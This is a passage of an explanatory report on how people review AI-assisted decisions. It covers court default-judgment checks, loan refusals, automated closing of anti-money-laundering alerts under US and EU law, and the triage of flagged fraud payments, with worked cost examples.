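The results for serious defects are encouraging but rest on few cases. In 11 of the 204 paired case reviews, the file had a defect that should have prevented a judgment. Students without the tool rejected eight of these and students with it rejected nine. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for too much. Students without the tool caught 11 of these and students with it caught 17. Quotations help less when students have to piece them together. Both groups caught only three of the six defects that required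 tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning across documents.

Students using the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference could be due to chance. This is better than the average result Vaccaro and colleagues found, possibly because the students could verify what they read.

Reviewers may also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reply to Vaccaro and colleagues, reanalyses the 74 studies behind their results. In studies that gave participants both explanations and feedback on outcomes, people working with the AI tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. The studies may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that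 feedback caused the improvement. It is plausible, though, because a reviewer who never hears what happened to the loans she approved can't discover which explanations mislead her. Professionals in the JRC's follow-up interviews complained that they lacked this feedback.

No employer can give reviewers complete feedback on their decisions. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same "selective label" problem in criminal justice, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a lender relies only on repayment records, its reviewers will learn which loans they were wrong to approve but not which they were wrong to refuse. Successful appeals identify some of those wrongly refused loans.

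### How much time the reviewer has

Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds for each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Defects should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced it in 10%, and another 32% needed corrected papers first. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

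The students who worked without AI rejected eight of 11 such cases. Their advantages included up to ten minutes for each case, a checklist, fresh training and the knowledge that researchers would mark their answers. The comparison still suggests that a court could catch more errors without buying software.

Reviewers with too little time often try to check too much. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. The workshops were small, and the researchers recorded participants' experiences rather than how many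 errors they caught, so the results cannot show whether the preferred methods work better.

An employer can set a minimum review time by timing competent reviewers on real files, including some where the AI was wrong, to find how short a review can be before they start to miss errors. Suppose the minimum is eight minutes and the software produces 240 recommendations a day. The reviews would take 32 hours a day, which requires five people working seven hours each. If the employer has only three reviewers, it must hire more people, accept delays or send them fewer cases. Three reviewers could get through all 240 cases at five minutes each, but they would miss errors that a longer review would catch.

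The minimum review time should apply to the average across a shift. If the software blocks a decision until eight minutes have passed, reviewers will learn to wait for the time to run out on easy cases, and may still feel rushed on a hard one.

### What an override costs the reviewer

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

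Managers can discourage overrides without prohibiting them. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. The review form can add to this pressure. If accepting takes one click but overriding requires a written justification that takes six minutes, a reviewer with eight minutes per case has only two left to read the file when she overrides. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes the extra work of overriding.

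Loyalty to the employer also matters. In the JRC's interviews, professionals said they saw their role as representing their company's point of view, and that they put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for more guidance on when to override. A rule that merely permits overrides is therefore unlikely to be enough. The employer has to tell reviewers that it wants errors corrected even when this costs money.

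Paying reviewers for better decisions seems less effective. The JRC's participants stood to earn more by choosing better applicants and still ignored advice that would have helped them. But the sums were only a few euros, and a bonus worth a fifth of someone's salary might have a different effect.

Not every override is a good one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing, race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from the advice. Those departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Employers therefore have to protect reviewers who disagree in good faith while also examining overrides as a group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of its experiment, recommends setting clear guidelines on overriding and giving decision-makers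 data on their performance and possible biases.

### Green's case against relying on review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American technology policy researcher Ben Green, makes the best-known argument against laws that rely on human reviewers. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, so the policies leave a flawed algorithm's errors in place while making its use look legitimate. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. He proposed shifting the burden of proof to institutions, which would have to show that their oversight works before relying on it.

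Some hospitals' experience with IBM's Watson for Oncology fits Green's account. The system was designed to recommend cancer treatments, and some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but according to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. The JRC's results also support Green on discrimination. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

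Other evidence is harder for him to explain. The law students corrected most of the court tool's errors. In the first randomised field trial of risk scores with a real judge's decisions, which covered 1,891 cases, the judge followed the score in 70% of the decisions made with one. Error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without the score. A further analysis of the trial found that the score alone made more errors than unaided human decisions and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Following it every time would have made the decisions worse, so the judge's freedom to depart from it was probably worth having.

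Defenders of human review can also reply that it helps hold people accountable for decisions and helps those affected appeal them, so it could be worth requiring even if accuracy stayed the same.

The evidence only partly supports this reply. An organisation can always name the person who signed, but to hold her responsible, it helps to know whether she used her own judgement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that undue influence by a machine is very difficult to prove. This is especially so for fairness, where people disagree about what the right outcome would have been. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof.

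Appeals help only the people who file them, and few people may do so. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond to the case. If the court relied on debtors to point out defects, it would miss nearly all of them.

Green is therefore right that requiring a review does not show that the review works. His proposal should also require institutions to test the new review against their current process. The Los Angeles court's existing process was entirely human and let serious defects through. If the court had demanded proof only from the new arrangement, it could have kept a worse one. The comparison should test separately whether reviewers catch errors, whether they can explain their decisions, and whether appeals reach the people who need them.

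The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also argued for compulsory testing, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose ideas the EDPS summarises, proposes that organisations publish the results of such tests and rotate the people who supervise the AI.

### Why a short trial can mislead

The JRC's professionals and the law students each worked through 12 cases or choices. At eight minutes a case, a full-time reviewer gets through about 50 a day and more than 6,000 in six months. By then she may trust the software too much, have stopped paying attention to it, or have learned when it goes wrong.

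*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials had dealt with the effects of repeated use. It defines four effects that a trial could measure. The figures below illustrate them with invented numbers of errors caught per 100.

| Reviewers | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Have never used the tool | 70 |
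| Are using it for the first time | 80 |
| Have used it on every case for six months | 65 |
| Used it for six months, then lost it | 60 |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 80 − 70 = 10. The habituation effect is the change from long use, 65 − 80 = −15. Their sum, 10 − 15 = −5, is the global effect, which is what an organisation gets if it adopts the tool permanently. The skilling effect, 60 − 70 = −10, measures how much worse reviewers have become at working alone. A one-day trial would measure only the gain of 10 and lead the organisation to adopt a tool that eventually lowers the number of errors caught.

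Habituation in real use could make reviewers rely on a system either more or less. In Virginia the influence of risk scores on sentencing fell over time, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take as reassurance against automation bias. It could equally mean that judges had begun to ignore useful advice. People who see a system make mistakes early may distrust it long afterwards, while a reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that months of use could change their results and are planning a year-long study with the court.

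The usual trial randomises cases, which can hide these changes. If a reviewer sees recommendations on a random half of her cases, the habits she forms on that half will affect how she handles the other half, which then no longer shows how she would work without AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead. Some always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different dates. A bank with 40 reviewers could do this over six months, although the estimates would be rough with so few people.

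### A sample policy clause

The clause below is for a lender whose software recommends loan refusals. The eight minutes in the clause is a placeholder for the figure from the lender's own timings, and a legal adviser should check the wording against local law.

> A trained reviewer decides every application that the system recommends refusing. She may approve it, refuse it or change its terms, and needs no one's consent to override the recommendation. Before she decides, the lender gives her the full application, the records behind the score, anything the applicant has said in reply, and a current list of the system's known errors. The system links to the relevant passage in any document it relies on. Every three months the lender tells her how her earlier decisions turned out, including any that an appeal reversed. The lender allows an average of at least eight minutes per application across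 each shift, and more when the reviewer asks for it. If the queue grows too long, the manager adds reviewers or extends the deadline, but may not shorten the reviews. The reviewer gives a short reason for every decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. The lender sets no target for agreement, and will not discipline a reviewer, lower her rating or reduce her pay because she overrode a recommendation in good faith, even if the recommendation later proves correct. It may examine decisions as a group for errors and unfair treatment. The lender tests whether reviewers catch the system's errors before it first relies on this procedure, and again after six months. If they catch fewer than under the previous procedure, the lender stops using the recommendations until it has corrected the cause.

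## Reviewing money-laundering alerts

A bank that lets AI close money-laundering alerts must look for wrongly closed ones itself, because nobody will appeal them. The customer usually never learns that the alert existed, and the authorities never receive a report. Loan refusals are different because the customer can appeal, which may expose a reviewer's mistake.

The European Union will soon not allow AI to be the final actor in some decisions about customers. Consultancies often tell banks that regulators will not accept AI in this role, but that overstates the American rules. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, accepted that software could file one type of suspicious activity report (SAR) before anyone had investigated the case. In both places, it is less clear whether software may close an alert.

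### From alert to report

Suppose the owner of a café in Ohio deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday. US banks must report to FinCEN cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting up cash to avoid that report is called structuring, and it is illegal under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert.

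Monitoring is the most automated step. Software checks transactions against fixed rules, such as one that flags three cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 in a week, or scores them with a statistical model. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that an official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), speaking about structuring, said banks don't have to look through information manually "if it doesn't pop up on your automated system". People still have to choose the rules and thresholds, which determine which transactions reviewers see.

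At first review, an analyst looks for an ordinary explanation. If the alert concerns a café's deposits, the AI can collect the deposit history, compare it with those of similar businesses and recommend closing the alert or passing it on. The analyst should decide whether the explanation fits this customer. Deposits of about $28,000 a week are probably the café's takings if it has banked that much for six years, but probably not if it opened last month and has six tables.

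An investigator takes over the alerts that the analyst cannot explain. AI can help by tracing transfers between accounts, searching the news and drafting a timeline. The investigator decides what to ask the customer and whether to believe the answers. She also needs to open the articles behind any news summary, because an error such as reporting an arrest as a conviction could decide the case.

The last step is deciding whether to file a SAR. A bank must file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if, for example, it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators said in joint answers to common questions that cash deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. Software can fill in the form and draft the narrative, but a person should judge whether the café owner was avoiding a report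 or just depositing her takings. The OCC's letter allows a limited exception.

The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may be grounds for one. If it had no suspect on that date, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one. A bank that detects the facts on 1 March must file by 31 March, or by 30 April if it had no suspect.

Such facts may be detected only after the alert, when an analyst looks at the account. The cautious approach is to count the days from the alert, as the bank that wrote to the OCC generally planned to do. An alert that waits 25 days in a queue then leaves five days for everything else. Software can help by putting the oldest alerts first.

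After filing, the bank does not have to separately review whether the activity has continued. It can rely on its normal monitoring if that is reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity. Banks that prefer FinCEN's optional timetable for continuing activity file another report covering the 90 days after the first one. In the March example, that period would end on 29 June and the second report would be due by 29 July.

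A person should make the separate decision of whether to keep the customer. In *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, the law firm WilmerHale says banks often filed structuring reports on restaurants and other small businesses with legitimate reasons for making several cash deposits. Some of these businesses may have lost access to banking because banks believed they should drop customers who appeared in many reports. If software files the reports and then counts them as grounds for closing the account, a customer can lose the account without any new evidence against them.

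### Whether to record why an alert was closed

An analyst who closes the café's alert does not have to write down why. The joint answers of October 2025 confirm that banks are neither required nor expected under US anti-money-laundering law to document a decision not to file. A bank that chooses to do so can usually write a short statement, with more detail for complex investigations. FinCEN and the other regulators described this as a clarification that did not change the legal requirements.

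Banks had reason to believe otherwise because, according to the law firm WilmerHale, regulators often required substantial documentation, and enforcement lawyers were known to second-guess decisions that banks had not exhaustively justified. The firm thinks many banks may keep recording their reasons, partly for quality assurance. In *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs*, the law firm King & Spalding finds some ambiguity in guidance that says no record is necessary and then discusses how much documentation is appropriate.

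Banks have more reason to keep records when software closes the alert. A manager can ask an analyst why she closed one, at least while she remembers. To reconstruct a software decision after the next update, the bank needs the data the software used, the version that was running and the reason it recorded. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, complained that every hour spent documenting a decision not to file is an hour not spent protecting Americans. That objection is weak when a computer can store the record in a fraction of a second.

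A short record also lets a later reviewer compare two alerts. Suppose the software closes one alert on the café because the deposits match its sales, and another because the owner explained that she had sold a van. A reviewer who sees both reasons can ask why the money from the van looks like café sales.

### Decisions that need a person under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets anti-money-laundering rules that bind banks and many other businesses directly, so they no longer depend on how each country writes them into national law. It applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows decisions that result from automated processes or AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to:

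- enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship;
- increase or decrease the checks the bank makes on a customer.

The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The article does not define "meaningful", but the employee presumably needs authority to change the result, as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

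Unlike Article 22, Article 76 applies even when the effect is minor, and to decisions in the customer's favour as well as against her. Software that accepts a new customer therefore needs human intervention too, presumably because accepting a money launderer can do more harm than turning away an honest customer. An online bank that opens accounts in minutes with no employee involved may have to change its process. It could argue that employees intervene meaningfully by checking a sample of new accounts, but the words "any decision" make this a weak argument.

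A customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except for a report of suspicion under Article 69, the European counterpart of a SAR. If a bank ends a relationship after filing such a report, its employee has to explain the closure without revealing the report. The employee might be able to cite, for instance, the customer's failure to show where a deposit came from. A customer who has provided the documents can contest that reason but still cannot contest the suspicion.

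The article also limits automated systems to data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks, and it prohibits commercial reuse of personal data processed under the regulation. If the bank processes data about criminal matters, it needs procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. An AI tool that summarises news about customers should therefore label each item with one of these categories, and the investigator should check the label against the news story.

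### Is closing an alert on the list?

On an ordinary reading, closing an alert is not one of the listed decisions. The customer keeps her account, the bank makes the same checks as before, and no occasional transaction depends on the result. A bank could let software close such an alert without breaching this part of Article 76.

Closing an alert does not seem to be a decision to "maintain" the customer relationship, even though it allows the relationship to continue. A bank that dismisses an alert about three deposits has normally not considered whether to keep the customer. If the lawmakers had wanted a person to examine every alert, they could have put alerts on the list.

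Some closures, however, amount to a listed decision and so need a person, whatever the action is called in the software. A bank might open an alert to decide whether to keep a customer after her arrest, so closing it means keeping her. At another bank, closing an alert might automatically lower the customer's risk rating, so that she faces fewer checks. A money-transfer shop might hold a one-off payment until someone resolves the alert, so closing it sends the money.

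A bank that wants to automate closures in the EU should therefore make sure that closing an alert changes nothing else. Any proposal to change a customer's rating should go to an employee as a separate recommendation. Courts have not yet interpreted Article 76, so a bank that automates closures takes some legal risk even if it separates them from rating changes.

### American rules on AI in anti-money-laundering work

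In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, which are the policies, testing and training that US financial firms must maintain. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) encourages firms to consider machine learning and generative AI but does not require either. Under the proposal, firms that experiment responsibly would face no added risk of enforcement or significant supervisory action solely because they used new technology. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank uses tools such as AI in ways that demonstrate an effective programme, according to the bureau's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

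This protects a bank's choice of technology, but the bank could still face action if AI closed thousands of alerts that the bank should have investigated. If a bank's programme is properly designed, the proposal reserves enforcement for significant or systemic failures to carry it out. FinCEN's examples include monitoring systems that fail to capture material volumes or types of transactions, and warnings that a bank consistently ignores. One wrongly closed alert would probably not qualify, but a model that closed every alert about one type of fraud might.

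The proposal also sets no standard for how accurate an AI system must be or which alerts it may close. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, lists the effective deployment of AI among the reforms that the rule does not cover. The proposal offers encouragement to banks that want to automate closures, but no permission specific enough to rely on.

FinCEN had not issued a final rule by 10 September 2026. On that date, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a web seminar sponsored by the software vendor Unit21, advised banks on preparing for one. The proposal would take effect 12 months after the final rule, so the existing programme rules would apply until at least September 2027.

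The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC on 17 April, replaces the 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, and rescinds a 2021 statement on how model-risk principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems. It covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

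The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes fixed rules that aren't based on statistical theory. For the café's alert, a bank might use a fixed rule that flags the deposits, a statistical model that scores them as low risk, and an AI agent that reads the file and closes the alert. The guidance would cover only the statistical model, even though the agent takes the final step.

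The exclusion neither permits nor forbids using the agent. The bank must still monitor and report, and it would be strange to test the model that scores alerts more carefully than the agent that closes them. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank could sensibly apply the same principles to an agent: test it before use, have someone independent challenge the results, and keep monitoring it.

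### Can AI be the final actor?

In a 2019 letter, the OCC responded to a bank that wanted to automate its reports on structuring by US consumers. The bank's software would identify suspicious patterns of cash deposits, write the narrative and file the suspicious activity report (SAR) without a manual investigation first. The OCC concluded that this could comply with its regulations, subject to conditions.

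The bank had proposed several safeguards. An alert would go to an investigator if it involved anything besides structuring, if the customer had been the subject of an earlier SAR, or if other high-risk activities, such as wires to certain countries, occurred at about the same time. If any new alert arose within 90 days of the filing, someone would review both the old and the new transactions. A request from law enforcement for the underlying data would also trigger an investigation. Employees would check a sample of the filed reports and amend any that were deficient.

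The OCC accepted automation here because the judgement is relatively simple. The size and timing of cash deposits can give a bank an objective reason to suspect structuring. But when activity is merely unusual for a customer, the bank has to examine the available facts and consider whether there is a reasonable explanation. On this reasoning, what a bank may automate depends on the kind of suspicion, and more capable AI might allow software to handle more kinds.

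The OCC based the letter on one bank's description of its process and did not speak for FinCEN, which has final authority over the Bank Secrecy Act. The OCC also refused the bank's request for protection from penalties during the experiment. The 2025 joint answers leave the letter in place, but they make fully automatic filing harder to justify if the software looks only for deposits near $10,000, which the regulators consider insufficient on their own.

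The letter still contradicts the consultancies' claim as it applies to filing, but it does not settle whether AI may close an alert. An official can ignore a report that software wrongly files, although the customer may suffer if the bank holds it against her. But if software wrongly closes an alert, no official learns of the case. The OCC itself warned that automation could leave suspicious activity unreported because nobody had looked closely enough.

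There is a good argument for letting software close alerts automatically. A bank may set its monitoring thresholds so that small or ordinary transactions never raise an alert, and no one reviews them. If a bank may raise a threshold and lose 6,000 alerts a month, it seems odd to forbid it from generating those alerts and using better software to examine and close them. A strict rule against automatic closure could encourage banks to raise their thresholds, which would leave less evidence of what they had missed.

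The difference is that an alert shows that the bank's own system detected something unusual. If the transactions later prove criminal, a prosecutor can argue that the bank had reason to suspect them and ignored it. The bank can reply that an alert is only a prompt to check and that its software did check. That reply would be stronger if the check was good, for example if the software had analyzed the café's six years of deposits rather than just given the alert a low score.

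The consultancies' claim is wrong as a statement of law for some filings and unproven for closures. It is still sound advice for cases that depend on a customer's explanation or on evidence from several sources, but it is less persuasive for thousands of near-identical alerts that reviewers almost always close.

### What vendors' figures count

Software vendors often say that 90% or more of anti-money-laundering alerts are false alarms. They have an interest in a high figure because they sell tools to reduce it. The figure is plausible because laundering is rare, but it depends on what a vendor counts.

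Most counts of false alarms include every alert that did not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). But a SAR records only a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether the customer committed a crime. The count therefore rises when an analyst closes an alert on a real launderer, and falls when a bank files defensively on innocent customers, which makes its monitoring look more precise.

Vendors also advertise AI agents by the share of alerts they close or the time they save. Neither figure shows whether the agent closed the right alerts, since an agent that closed every alert would score 100% on the first and save all of the analysts' time. Before buying an agent, a bank should ask how many reportable cases were among the alerts it closed, who checked those alerts, and whether the checkers knew the agent's decision. Independent figures of this kind are hard to find, so the bank will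 probably have to test the agent on its own past alerts.

### Closing 6,000 alerts unseen

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 warrant a suspicious activity report (SAR). An AI model places 6,000 of the alerts in a low-risk band, including 12 of the 400 that warrant a SAR. Analysts spend 20 minutes on each alert.

| | Low-risk band | Other alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
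| Alerts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Reportable cases | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Share reportable | 0.2% | 9.7% | 4% |
| Review time | 2,000 hours | 1,333 hours | 3,333 hours |
| Hours per reportable case | 167 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

If the software closes every alert in the band without human review, the bank saves 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 14 people at 140 hours each. It also misses 12 of the 400 reportable cases each month (3%), or 144 a year.

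The comparison assumes that analysts would have caught all 12 cases, which is optimistic. Only one in 500 alerts in the low-risk band is reportable, so an analyst may well have stopped expecting any. If analysts would have caught only half, automatic closure means the bank fails to report six cases a month that it would otherwise have reported.

Much also depends on how the bank uses the 2,000 hours it saves. Analysts could spend them on the other 4,000 alerts, which would raise the time for each from 20 minutes to 50. If this helped them catch just over three percentage points more of the 388 reportable cases among those alerts, they would find another 12 and make up the whole loss. If the bank dismisses the 14 analysts instead, it keeps the money, but the 12 cases go unreported.

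The 12 cases lost in the low-risk band might matter more than the 12 that analysts gain elsewhere, because terrorist financing can involve small, ordinary-looking payments. The bank should look at what those cases were before it decides whether 3% is acceptable. It should also expect the figure to change, since criminals who learn which transactions attract no attention will make more of them.

The bank knows that the band contains 12 reportable cases only because people have reviewed its alerts. Once they stop, the estimate becomes less reliable over time, so the bank needs to keep sampling closed alerts to check it.

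### Who may accept the trade

US law does not set a permitted rate of missed cases. FinCEN acknowledges in its proposal that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and it wants banks to direct more resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Both points favour moving analysts from the low-risk band to harder cases, but they support cutting spending only if the bank's risk assessment justifies the cut.

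A bank also cannot ignore a suspicion it already has. If an analyst opens one of the 12 alerts and finds grounds for a report, the bank must file one, even if its policy tolerates a 3% miss rate. It is less clear whether the bank has "reason to suspect" something when it knows that 12 of 6,000 alerts are reportable but not which ones. A one-in-500 chance seems too small to cast suspicion on any single customer, but the bank knows that it will miss some cases, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it chose this band and this number.

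The bank's anti-money-laundering officer is the natural choice to propose the trade-off. Under FinCEN's proposal, the officer would be responsible for establishing and implementing the programme, and FinCEN expects her to have real decision-making power and adequate resources. If she delegated the decision to a model, she would still be responsible for it. The analyst should not have to accept the trade-off, because she did not choose the thresholds and may not know the miss rate. The vendor should not accept it either, because it does not bear the bank's legal duties.

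The board or senior managers should also approve the trade-off, because it changes what the bank is willing to miss. FinCEN's proposal would require either the board or senior managers to approve the written programme, though FinCEN asked for comments on whether they must also approve details such as monitoring settings. They should see the hours the bank expects to save and, more importantly, the number of reportable cases it expects to miss. A request that mentions only "a 60% reduction in manual reviews" leaves out the missed cases.

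Even a board has a conflict of interest here, because the bank keeps the savings while the victims of the crimes behind the 12 cases bear much of the harm. This is a good reason to show the plan to the bank's supervisor before starting, as the bank in the structuring case did. The supervisor may decline to approve it, but can at least object before the software has closed any alerts.

The bank could adapt the safeguards in the OCC letter to reduce the risk of closing alerts automatically. It could exclude alerts from the automatic band if they involve high-risk countries or customers with an earlier SAR. If a customer whose alert the software closed triggers another within 90 days, an analyst could review both together. A request from law enforcement could also reopen the closed alert. If these exclusions moved 1,000 alerts, including seven of the reportable cases, back to analysts, the bank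 would lose 333 of the 2,000 hours saved and reduce the expected misses from 12 a month to five.

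## Reviewing blocked payments

A bank learns of many of its fraud-screening mistakes without looking for them. Shoppers know at once when a card payment fails and complain if it was wrongly blocked, and victims of wrongly approved payments want their money back. Customers flagged for possible money laundering, by contrast, usually never hear about the alert. But a bank has less than a second to approve or refuse a card payment, whereas a US bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

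The software decides on its own because nobody can read a case fast enough. Analysts can examine a transfer if the law lets the bank hold it. They can also review a selected share of flagged card payments after the software's decision, then unblock the card or stop the next purchase. An online shop can check a suspicious order before sending the goods. In most other cases, a person gets involved only when the customer complains.

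### How long a bank may hold a payment

The British power to delay suspicious transfers covers sterling payments made wholly within the UK. It excludes payments that the payee initiates, including by card, so it can't be used to hold an ordinary shop purchase for review.

The extra time is counted in business days, although the law firm CMS describes it as up to 72 hours in *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. If a bank receives an order on a Thursday, it must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Friday and can hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the payee's bank. Once it establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so at once. The Financial Conduct Authority rules out a policy of always waiting until the fourth day.

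The EU plans to require banks to suspend a payment when they have "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, under the compromise text of its Payment Services Regulation in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). If a bank had such reasons and let the payment through, the payer would not bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank would have to prove that it followed the rule. As in Britain, being unusual would not be enough to make a payment suspicious.

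For an ordinary transfer, the bank has until the end of the next business day to contact the payer and decide. For an instant transfer, the bank must notify the payer of a refusal within ten seconds of receiving the order, and it does not have to question the payer first. Ten seconds is too short for a person to review the case, so human review can happen only after the refusal.

The text also regulates the monitoring behind these decisions. Banks may use the payer's history, usual behaviour and device details, as well as information about the payee. Their systems must at least take into account the amount, known fraud scenarios, stolen login details and signs of malware. Banks must share data about suspected fraudsters with one another, but a bank may not close an account based solely on another bank's information without assessing it.

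These rules do not apply yet. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. Some article numbers have changed since the April text, so compliance teams should look up provisions by subject rather than by number.

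Neither the British nor the EU rules fully deal with a customer who trusts the fraudster. Banks told the Financial Conduct Authority that if they refused such a payment, the customer might send it through another bank. The regulator replied that a bank may try to talk the customer out of it.

Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, a police officer who reasonably believes that someone is about to pay a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. As passed, the Act limits an order to 30 days and allows up to five extensions of 30 days each, though these periods may have changed since. The customer can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. An order to several banks stops the customer from switching between them, but it can also keep a competent adult from their own money for months.

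### Which payments reach an analyst

A bank that flags more payments than its analysts can review has to choose which ones they check. The fraud score alone is not enough to decide this, because it doesn't account for how much it would cost to block a legitimate payment or release a fraudulent one.

The bank converts the score into a probability of fraud, p. If the amount at risk is A, releasing the payment has an expected cost of pA. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, where C is the harm of blocking a legitimate payment. Software acting alone should choose the option with the lower expected cost. A reviewer who made no mistakes would save the bank that lower cost, so a review is worth most when both expected costs are high.

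Suppose a customer sends £5,000 to a new account, the probability of fraud is 10%, and a wrong block would do £500 of harm because the money is a deposit on a flat. Releasing the payment has an expected cost of £500 and blocking it £450, so a review could save up to £450. For a £200 card payment with a 90% probability of fraud, where a wrong block would do £20 of harm, releasing has an expected cost of £180 and blocking £2. A review could save at most £2, so the software may as well block the payment without one.

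The £5,000 transfer is therefore the more uncertain case for this purpose, although the two probabilities are equally far from 50%. The result depends heavily on C, which banks rarely know. A bank that sets C at zero will conclude that it should block every payment.

The last step is to account for the analysts' time. If the transfer takes 15 minutes to review and the card payment takes three, reviewing the transfer saves up to £30 a minute and reviewing the card payment saves about 67p a minute. The bank can rank cases by savings per minute and work down the list until the analysts run out of time for the day. It should keep some time back for complaints, which arrive in no particular order.

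### One day's flags

Suppose a bank handles one million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 5,000 payments, including 700 of the frauds, so precision is 14% and sensitivity is 70%. The flagged frauds are worth £600,000 in total, and the analysts can review 800 flags. The table uses these invented figures to compare three ways of choosing which flags to review.

| Flags sent to analysts | Frauds among the 800 | Value of those frauds | Legitimate payments among the 800 |
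|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 500 | £250,000 | 300 |
| Largest amounts | 112 | £450,000 | 688 |
| Most uncertain scores | 320 | £200,000 | 480 |

Which flags the bank should review depends on what happens to the other 4,200. If it releases those payments, reviewing the flags with the highest scores stops the most frauds, while reviewing those with the largest amounts saves the most money. Large scams can have low scores because a fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment herself, from her own phone.

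If the bank instead blocks every flagged payment it does not review, it stops all 700 frauds whatever the analysts do. The analysts' job is then to unblock legitimate customers. Reviewing the largest amounts unblocks 688 of them, the most of the three options, but leaves another 3,612 blocked.

Having analysts review only the uncertain scores makes sense when the software can decide the high and low scores on its own. Suppose 300 flagged payments score above the uncertain group, of which 270 are fraudulent, and 3,900 score below it, of which 110 are fraudulent. The bank blocks the 300, sends the 800 uncertain cases to analysts and releases the rest. If the analysts make no mistakes, the bank stops 590 frauds and wrongly blocks 30 payments.

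In this example, the 110 frauds that the bank releases are worth £300,000, half the total, so this arrangement looks best only if the value of the frauds is ignored. The bank could improve it by reserving perhaps 200 of the 800 reviews for large transfers with low scores. It can often hold these transfers while someone phones the customer.

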